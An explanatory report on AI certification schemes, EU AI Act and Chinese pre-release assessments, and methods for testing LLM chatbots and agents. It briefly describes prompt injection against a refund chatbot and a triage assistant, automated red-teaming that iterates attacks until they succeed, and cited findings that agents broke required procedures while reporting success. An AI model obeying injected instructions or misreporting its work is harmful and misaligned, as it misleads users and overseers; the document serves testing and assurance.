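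The draft requires the audit team to understand both the client's technology and its line of business. One person may not know enough about both, so a certifier can combine several people's skills. A team auditing a maker of medical chatbots, for example, would need to know about language models and healthcare.

Certifiers also need insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' annual revenue. It covers damage from organisational failures to comply with 42001, not product liability, so it may not pay a customer who loses money to a faulty chatbot.

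Audit time depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems. A firm with ten such workers would start from a shorter audit than a firm with 500, even if its chatbot served more customers. The certifier can then adjust the time for other factors.

### Why a 42001 certificate is weak evidence about one system

Under 42001, the organisation sets many of its own targets, including its AI objectives. ISO also defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own data requirements. Suppose the chatbot firm aims for 80% correct refund answers, measures 81% and records the result properly. The firm has met its objective, but the chatbot is not accurate enough for a shop that needs 95%.

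The auditor also does not have to check the chatbot's answers. If the firm's procedure requires a test before each release, the auditor can look for the test report and the manager's approval without repeating the test.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten AI governance instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. It rates 42001 "strong" for assurance and life-cycle coverage, but "none" for evidence of real-world impact. It argues that a system could satisfy 42001, the EU's AI Act and the US government's risk framework and still bring its users no measurable benefit. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from published documents, and the paper also proposes a new kind of certification based on outcomes. But the point about impact follows from the design of 42001, which has no pass mark for what a system achieves.

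Certifying the organisation has one advantage over testing the product. A test result may be out of date once the firm changes the underlying model, whereas the firm's procedure for checking new models can stay in place. A buyer who expects frequent updates has good reason to want both a certificate for the organisation and a test of the product. Under ISO's draft of 42006, a scheme that certifies products can use an existing 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks.

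The standard now has a European edition, which the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2026), adopted in May. That alone does not make it a harmonised standard for the AI Act. Firms that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law.

### Certifying one product's risk controls

BSI, the British Standards Institution, announced three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. One of them, the AI Risk Management Assessment, examines how well a firm identifies, controls and manages the risks of a particular product, model or system. BSI based it on the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 and in the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A firm that passes gets a certificate, a technical report and the right to display BSI's Mark of Trust.

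This assessment would be more useful to the shop than a 42001 certificate because it concerns the refund chatbot the shop is buying. An assessor could ask why the firm chose a limit of 50 euros and what happens when a customer tries to get around it. The assessment's certificate would still be about risk management, so the shop would need separate results to know how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer. BSI intends the scheme for products that don't legally need an outside assessment, and the scheme does not replace that assessment where the law requires it.

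Some schemes cover only one type of risk. HITRUST, a US certifier that specialises in information security, offers a certificate for the security of deployed AI systems. Firms must meet up to 44 requirements aimed at 13 threats, including prompt injection. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on which general HITRUST assessment the firm combines it with. HITRUST warns that certified firms still have to deal with privacy, ethics and transparency.

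### Testing the finished application

BSI's AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models tests chatbots, summarisation tools and systems that look up documents before answering. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant or toxic, and how good summaries are. BSI tests the whole application because a company's own data, instructions and filters can change how the underlying model behaves.

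The customer receives an independent evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. Biometric Update does not mention a certificate or a pass mark for this scheme, so a supplier that advertises "assessed by BSI" may have had poor results. A buyer should ask to see the report.

BSI's remaining scheme covers biometric AI that the EU treats as high-risk, such as systems that recognise people at a distance or infer their emotions. It excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. BSI reviews the technical documents, the maker's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. It follows a procedure that the AI Act sets out for notified bodies, but BSI is not yet a notified body. For now the service is a pilot that helps firms prepare, and it can't provide the formal certification. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA,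 a German testing company, in March for the same three categories of system, but DEKRA has not announced that it has been designated as a notified body either.

In its launch material, BSI cited a FocalData survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. BSI sells such validation, which can mean quite different things across its schemes.

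### AIUC-1 for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for certified agents, launched it in 2025. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, describes the standard's requirements domain by domain. The right-hand column below applies them to the refund chatbot.

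| Domain | Requirements | What they cover | What an assessor might check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | Data collection, leaks of personal data, intellectual property | Whether one shop's customers can see another shop's orders |
| Security | 9 | Hostile inputs, access rights, unauthorised actions | Whether a pasted instruction can trigger a refund |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful or out-of-scope outputs, monitoring, human review | Whether the chatbot gives medical advice |
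| Reliability | 4 | Invented facts, unsafe use of tools | Whether it makes up a returns policy or exceeds 50 euros |
| Accountability | 11 | Plans for failures, approval of changes, checks on suppliers | Who approved the latest model |
| Society | 2 | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Whether it helps someone write malicious software |

These add up to 45 requirements, but Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service, gives 51, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. A buyer should therefore ask which version of the standard an agent met. The requirements also depend on what the agent can do, so one that only writes text faces fewer than one that runs code.

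Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to assess against the AIUC-1 standard, describes four steps to certification in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards, then helps the client close them. Next, AIUC tests the agent with realistic attacks, checking for problems such as invented facts, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, the audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

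AIUC, rather than the auditor, issues the AIUC-1 certificate. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains that Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited, sends its report to AIUC. BSI also works on AIUC-1, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* limits BSI's role to auditing policies, processes and operational controls. A buyer who sees a well-known auditor's name should not assume that the auditor ran the attacks on the agent.

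AIUC-1's technical tests make it better evidence about a particular agent than 42001, but its certifiers work under looser rules. AIUC helps clients fix their agents and then certifies them. ISO's draft of 42006 would bar a certifier from doing the same with a client's AI management system. AIUC, rather than a national body, also accredits the auditors, as security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

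According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier also decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The chatbot firm could certify a version that answers questions and leave out the refund tool, which is where the shop could lose money. Zeltser also advises buyers to look closely at the tests for safety and society, because a supplier can meet some of those requirements with documents alone.

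The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who wants the latest quarterly results has to ask for them.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue and certAInty

Researchers have also tried to turn general principles into criteria that an assessor can check. The Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, published an assessment catalogue with six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues note that the catalogue combines measures for the development process with technical methods, which other guidelines tend not to do. A firm or buyer can use such a catalogue, which is not itself a certificate, to decide what to examine.

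Forster and colleagues developed a Swiss scheme, certAInty, with the certification company CertX. They analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and drew up a list of objectives. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical method. They also identified 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as robustness and explainability, because laws and standards rarely specify which method to use.

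For example, one objective is to define how to measure a system's performance. The applicant must choose suitable measures for each main task, justify that choice, and state the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data. The chatbot firm could propose the percentage of correct refund answers. The certifier would then have to decide whether that measure is good enough, since wrongly paying 5 euros would count the same as wrongly paying 50.

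The published version has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Of the objectives, 62 cover human oversight, 36 reliability, 29 transparency, 5 security and only 2 safety, and another 5 are general. The low count for safety doesn't prove that the safety assessment is poor, because one objective can involve a great deal of work. Fairness and privacy had not yet been added, so a buyer worried about discrimination would need something else.

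An applicant for certAInty first rates its system's risk as minimal, limited or high, and the certifier checks the rating. They then select the objectives that apply, and the certifier assesses compliance before issuing a certificate. Denzel, Forster and colleagues report in *certAInty* that they tried the workflow on a medical application, autonomous driving and a system that detects vehicles on construction sites. The scheme's developers ran these trials. The results suggest that assessors can apply the workflow to quite different products, but not that certified systems cause less harm.

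### The schemes compared

Biometric Update gives no validity period for BSI's new schemes, so the table leaves that question for the buyer to ask.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who issues the result | How long it lasts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance | How well any one system works |
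| BSI risk management | How a firm controls one product's risks | BSI | Ask BSI | Measured performance; legal approval |
| HITRUST AI security | Security of a deployed system | HITRUST | One or two years | Privacy, ethics and transparency |
| BSI performance assessment | Answers from a finished application | BSI, as an evaluation | Ask BSI | How the firm is run; legal approval |
| BSI biometric pilot | Documents, quality management and, where applicable, model and data | BSI, as preparation only | Ask BSI | Formal EU certification |
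| AIUC-1 | One agent and the controls around it | AIUC | One year, with quarterly tests | Tools and agents outside the chosen scope |
| certAInty | One system over its life cycle | A certifier such as CertX | Ask the certifier | Fairness and privacy, in the published version |

A firm with dozens of AI products might start with ISO/IEC 42001, because one audit can cover the processes behind all of them. A firm that sells one agent to cautious customers would probably get more from a test of that agent. If the law requires a particular assessment, the firm has to get it, whatever else it buys.

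### A hospital buys a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a patient's description of their symptoms and suggests how urgently they need care. The supplier shows the hospital a 42001 certificate with this scope: "The management system for the development and support of AI products for healthcare."

The hospital should first check that the certificate is valid, that an accredited body issued it, and that it covers the company and team that make the triage assistant. If all three are true, the hospital has some evidence that the supplier assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects failures, but none yet that the assistant recognises a heart attack.

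The hospital can then ask for documents that a certified supplier should already have, including the statement of applicability, the risk and impact assessments for the triage assistant, and the latest surveillance report. If the supplier has excluded controls on data or on outside companies, the hospital should read the reasons carefully, particularly if another company provides the underlying model.

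The hospital also needs test results for the finished assistant, and overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test patients need urgent care. The assistant wrongly rates 20 of them as non-urgent and 20 other patients as urgent. It is right about 960 patients, or 96%, but misses 40% of the urgent cases. The hospital should ask for the number of missed urgent cases, with separate figures for groups such as older patients and people who don't speak the local language well.

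BSI's performance assessment comes closest to this among the schemes above, since it tests the finished application. But general measures such as relevance and toxicity won't reveal a missed heart attack, so the hospital and the assessor would have to agree on clinical criteria. BSI's risk management certificate would be useful supporting evidence. AIUC-1 would matter more if the assistant could act on its own, for example by ordering blood tests. The hospital should also ask for proof of any legally required approval, since none of these voluntary certificates can replace it.

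Whichever scheme the supplier uses, the hospital needs a scope statement that lets its staff check whether the certificate covers the copy they have installed. It could read as follows, with invented names and figures:

> This certificate covers TriageAssist 3.2 as installed at Northfield Hospital, using language model M7 (build of 4 May 2026), instruction set 12 and triage protocol 2026-2. The installation can read patient records but cannot change them or order tests. It is certified to suggest one of five urgency levels for adults who walk into the emergency department and describe their symptoms in English or Polish. A triage nurse reviews every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The certificate does not cover children, patients who arrive by ambulance, telephone triage, other languages, or use without a nurse's review. The assessor tested this configuration in June 2026 against Northfield's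 triage criteria, version 2, which limit the share of urgent patients rated as non-urgent to 2%. The certificate expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, instructions, protocol or access rights without the assessor's written approval.

The statement includes the model's build as well as the product's version because the supplier could replace the model and keep calling the product 3.2. The access rights matter because an assistant that can order tests could do harm that one limited to reading records could not. The exclusions list the uses for which the hospital has no evidence. If it later wants to use the assistant for children, it will need new tests, even though the software is the same.

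Some of these conditions depend on the hospital. If nurses get so busy that they accept suggestions without reading them, the hospital is no longer using the assistant as certified, and the supplier may not know. The hospital should therefore record how often nurses change a suggestion and how long they spend on each one.

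## Assessments the law requires before release in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can usually carry out the assessment itself. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public have to test it against set pass marks and file it with the government.

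### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act identifies high-risk systems in two ways. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws or a safety component of one. Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

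The provider has to classify its system before release, mainly by its intended purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification. Under the draft, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person reviews its output, because the review does not change the system's purpose. AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company cannot avoid the rules by dividing a task among several agents.

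The refund chatbot is on neither list, so its provider doesn't need a conformity assessment but must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk under Annex III. The hospital's triage assistant would be too, because Annex III includes emergency triage, and it would probably also count as a medical device. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a system that falls under both annexes follows the procedure in the product law.

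A provider may also conclude that its system belongs to one of the eight areas but is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider still has to register the system in an EU database, where regulators can find it and question that conclusion.

### What the provider has to prepare

The main requirements for a high-risk system, set out in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They don't set minimum scores. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify whether 90% is enough for a tool that ranks job applicants.

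The provider writes technical documentation describing how it meets these requirements. For the recruitment tool, this would include the tool's purpose and design, the source of the training data, the test results, and how a recruiter can overrule a ranking.

Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system that includes procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting. This system resembles the one in ISO/IEC 42001, but it must meet legal requirements, not just the company's own objectives.

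### Who carries out the assessment

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control, and outsiders see the assessment only if a regulator asks. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the rules. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after release match the documentation.

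Under the alternative, in Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can ask for the training and test data. It has to run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. Otherwise, the certificate may be based entirely on the provider's tests.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
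| Other biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in the other seven areas of Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

Providers can therefore always assess themselves in seven of the eight areas, and sometimes in the eighth. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes notified bodies as responsible for evaluating systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, but Article 43 gives them a role in those areas only if the system is biometric. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to the other seven areas, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

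The provider of a biometric system that needs an Annex VII assessment can choose any notified body, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system. In that case, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Products under Annex I keep their existing procedures. A manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. But EU medical-device law usually requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the hospital's triage assistant would probably get an outside assessment, while a tool that selects people for job interviews would not.

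### The declaration, the CE marking and the register

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements. By drawing it up, the provider takes responsibility for compliance. The provider must keep the declaration for 10 years and show it to national authorities on request.

The provider then adds the CE marking, the "CE" symbol found on many products sold in Europe. Software can carry a digital version. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the symbol, so a buyer can tell that a recruitment tool with a CE marking but no number was assessed only by its provider.

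Providers of Annex III systems also have to register themselves and their systems in the EU database. Public authorities that use such a system register their use of it. The public can't see the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead of the EU database.

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for an Annex I system. Under either procedure, a system that is substantially modified must be assessed again.

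### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also warns companies not to expect another extension if the standards are late again, because the new dates are fixed.

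A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could therefore release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without a conformity assessment, as long as it made no significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule.

The missing documents are harmonised standards, which turn the law's general requirements into technical specifications. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write them, reviews the results and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

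The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it takes legal effect on 14 October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers that follow it can rely on a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

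EN 18286 doesn't cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A company could follow it fully and still have no agreed way to show that its system is accurate or that people can oversee it properly. The standards bodies have been working on further standards on topics such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

The gap matters most for biometric systems, whose providers can choose internal control under Article 43 only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. EN 18286 alone does not meet that condition, so these providers would need an assessment by a notified body until the other standards or specifications exist.

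Compliance depends heavily on these standards, so it also matters who writes them. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The shortage of notified bodies

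In May 2026, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* reported that several member states were behind schedule in designating notified bodies. Each state first has to choose the authority that will designate these bodies. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, Cyprus gave this job to its Commissioner of Communications, who also supervises the market, while Finland divided the work under the Act among existing authorities.

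Announcements by testing companies can make the EU's certification system look more advanced than it is. DEKRA describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the AI Act, and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* called it the first "officially authorized" organisation. Accreditation alone does not allow DEKRA to issue certificates under the Act. The Commission has to publish a list of notified bodies and the work each may do, which a provider can check before paying for an assessment.

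Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Biometric companies have less time, because their own duties start in December 2027.

### A trial self-certification

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an attempt to certify a system that recognises emotions from people's faces. The system controls RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes in response to a viewer's face, captured by a webcam. Emotion recognition falls under biometrics in Annex III. The EU has banned it in workplaces and education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban doesn't cover art installations.

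Autischer and colleagues used the Fraunhofer catalogue but assessed only reliability and fairness, because they lacked time for other dimensions that also carried medium risk. An earlier attempt had found problems that nobody could fix, because the original software was no longer in active development. This time they rebuilt the system so that they could improve and reassess it.

The rebuilt model had to classify each face as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But its confidence was only about 27%, so it was giving the four emotions almost equal probabilities. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads those probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.386 for four options.

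The existing documents gave accuracy figures but did not reveal this problem, which Autischer and colleagues found only by running the model. Internal control could miss similar problems because it requires the provider to examine its documentation but does not itself require a new test.

They then built a larger model, added a third set of face images and labelled the images by gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68.2%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 78.7%. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the real improvement could be larger or smaller than 14 points. The higher confidence also doesn't prove that the model is more reliable. A well-calibrated model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, and this model now appears overconfident by about 10 points.

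Accuracy was 69.8% for women and 66.2% for men. It was nearly 70% for faces labelled Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American. For people aged 70 or over, it was 45.6%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of older people and did not consider them the installation's main audience. They recorded this as a known limitation and concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness requirements.

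An outside assessor might have accepted that reasoning for an art installation, but would have had less reason to overlook the problem. If a developer chooses which dimensions to examine and which gaps to accept, whether the system passes depends heavily on those choices.

Autischer and colleagues point out that their result would not satisfy the AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it doesn't replace the legal procedure. A company selling this system would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after release. Until harmonised standards are available, a notified body would have to assess the system too.

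### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the refund chatbot. Their providers don't need an assessment by a notified body or a CE marking before release. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests.

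The Code lets a company do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company started looking for evaluators early and still couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company makes the initial judgement in both cases, so a signatory can release a model that no outsider has tested.

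The Code also asks companies to divide responsibility for risk internally. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. Companies have to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Filling the roles does not remove the need for independent evaluators.

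Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and fine their providers. The Act lets it demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports this work and that whistleblowers can report suspected violations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These powers do not require a company to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

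### China's security assessment and filing

China does require companies to go through a government process before release. Verma and colleagues describe how its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since 15 August 2023, provide for security assessments and inspections of services with significant public influence. In practice this includes most chatbots offered to the general public. Services not available to the public in China are exempt.

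The company assesses its own service or hires an assessor, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials review the submission and can test the model with their own questions. The procedure is called filing, but it works much like licensing because the company can't launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing. A business that builds its chatbot on an already filed model can usually complete a simpler local registration instead.

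TC260-003, a technical document issued in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks to test for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The company has to write its own banks of test questions, and TC260-003 sets their minimum size, the number of questions to sample and the pass marks.

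| What the assessor checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
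| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The question bank must cover China's political system, culture and history, and topics such as gender and health. The model can refuse no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300.

The pass mark for answers is less strict than it looks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, so 1,000 questions drawn at random from a bank of 2,000 could include only about 25 on any one risk. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The company also knows the questions in advance, although it has to update the banks at least once a month.

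With these numbers, Chinese companies still have a more definite target than European companies have under the AI Act. But "acceptable" also means politically acceptable, so a pass is partly evidence that a model follows the state's rules on speech. A foreign buyer can't treat a pass as a general finding that the model is safe.

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that succeeded TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies filing now should check their question banks, samples and pass marks against it. The "T" means it is formally a recommended standard, so the regulator still makes the binding decision.

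## Testing an AI application or agent for a certificate

Assessors of AI products have few fixed rules for testing, apart from China's question counts and pass marks. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out a fairly detailed voluntary procedure for products built on large language models, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents. Nine countries and the EU have also published joint advice for outside evaluators through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This advice leaves out hostile testing and most issues specific to agents, so an assessor of the refund chatbot would need other guidance for those.

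### Fixing the version, the failures and the pass marks

The assessor first records the version and use that will go in the scope statement. For the refund chatbot, the version includes the build of the language model, the firm's instructions, the filters on questions and answers, the returns policies the chatbot can look up, and the refund tool. The firm should not change any of these until the test is over.

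The next step is to list the failures that matter. IMDA's five common risks are inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, harmful or prohibited content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that get around the safeguards. A firm can rate each risk on such a list or start by asking what would hurt its customers most. IMDA finds that working through a list is more reassuring in high-stakes uses, while starting with harm to customers is often faster.

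IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that only hospital staff use. It treats inaccuracy and bias as real concerns but suggests that leaks and hostile prompts may matter less. An assessor should check whether that also holds for the hospital's triage assistant, because it reads what patients write. A patient who wants to be seen sooner could add an instruction to rate the case as urgent.

The firm and the assessor should then agree on pass marks before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a firm that aimed for 95% and got 93% can decide that 93% is good enough. IMDA sets no universal pass mark because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Pass marks also depend on which mistakes the firm most wants to avoid. A recruitment tool, for example, can be set to miss few strong candidates or to let through few weak ones.

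The refund chatbot needs several pass marks, because with only one, a rude reply would count the same as a wrong payment. The figures below are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays more than 50 euros, or pays the wrong person | Critical | 3,000 refund requests | No failures |
| Shows one customer's order to another | Critical | 3,000 questions about orders | No failures |
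| Gives a wrong answer about refunds | Serious | 1,000 questions | At least 95% correct |
| Refuses a refund the customer is owed | Serious | 500 valid requests | No more than 3% refused |
| Replies rudely | Minor | 200 conversations | No more than 5% rude |

### Finding or writing the test cases

Questions from past customers make good test cases because they show how people write. But a new product may have none, and old records often need work first, such as removing names and adding the correct answers. Testers therefore also write their own questions or have a language model produce variations on a small set of examples.

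IMDA recommends at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a broad one, with more edge cases when the risk is higher. The prompts should include spelling mistakes, vague requests and questions the chatbot isn't meant to answer. To check for bias, testers can compare results across groups of people, or change one detail, such as a customer's name, and see whether the decision changes.

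In the UK, CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) lets government teams choose which tests to combine based on the type of system, its use and the level of risk.

Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, save work and make products easier to compare. But the questions may have been in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, and the model may then score higher than it would on new questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private. In certification, keeping the questions private also prevents a firm from adjusting its product to those questions. If the firm fixes the product after seeing which questions it failed, the assessor needs new ones for the retest.

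### What to measure

The right measures depend on what the system does. Many chatbots are also retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering, and the refund chatbot is an agent as well.

| Type of system | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | Share of answers that are correct; share that are harmful; share of reasonable requests it refuses; how much its answers vary when the question stays the same |
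| Retrieval system | Whether it finds the right document; whether the document supports the answer; whether the answer leaves out anything important |
| Agent | Whether it picks the right tool and gives it the right inputs; whether the task is really done; whether it stays within its authority; how often it succeeds several times in a row; whether it reports its work truthfully |

Tests with the same name can measure different things. For example, a shop's policy might say that customers can return shoes within 30 days, and its chatbot might reply, "You have 30 days, and return postage is free." The policy doesn't mention postage, so the reply would pass a "faithfulness" test that checks only for contradictions but fail one that requires the policy to support every claim.

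An average score can also hide an error in the one fact that matters. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. A colonoscopy summary could get nearly everything right but give the wrong number of polyps, which might make it useless. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) describes how the testing firm Softserve checked the application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. Softserve compared the facts the application had extracted with a medical expert's list, then put those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see which recommendation resulted. Checks like these can show whether the application extracted the wrong facts or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

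IMDA recommends checking a system's intermediate steps even when its final answers are good, because a system that retrieves irrelevant documents can still answer correctly by chance and may get the next answer wrong.

With an agent, the assessor has to check what happened as well as what the agent wrote. If the agent writes "Your refund is on its way", the payment log should show a refund. The assessor also has to check the log of the agent's steps, because an agent can reach the right result while breaking the required procedure. The refund chatbot would do this if it paid the right customer the right amount without first checking who the customer was. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which agents broke the required procedure in 27% to 78% of their reported successes.

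### Running the tests, attacking the system and checking the grades

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the assessor should run each test several times and report the average and worst results. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt has only about a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9⁵).

The assessor then attacks the system, which is known as red teaming. People with technical skills try known tricks, while specialists and ordinary users try things that engineers might not think of. Automated tools can do some of this work. A language model writes an attack, reads the reply and revises the attack until the attack succeeds or the model stops. The testing firm PRISM Eval used this method to attack Changi Airport's chatbot thousands of times, testing for six kinds of harmful behaviour.

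A report should give results from attacks separately from results on ordinary questions, because the share of attacks that succeed depends heavily on who is attacking and how long they have. A result of "no successful attacks" means little unless the report also states how many people tried, for how long, and how much they knew about the system.

Ordinary code can check whether the chatbot paid the right amount, but free text is harder to grade. People grade it best but are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model instead. IMDA warns that these models can grade inconsistently and may give longer answers higher grades. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to compare automated grades with human grades on a representative sample.

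The overall rate of agreement can be misleading, though. Suppose experts regrade 200 answers and find 6 wrong ones, 4 of which the judge had passed. If the judge's other grades all match the experts', it agrees with them 98% of the time but misses two thirds of the failures. Experts should therefore regrade extra answers from the areas where failures are most likely.

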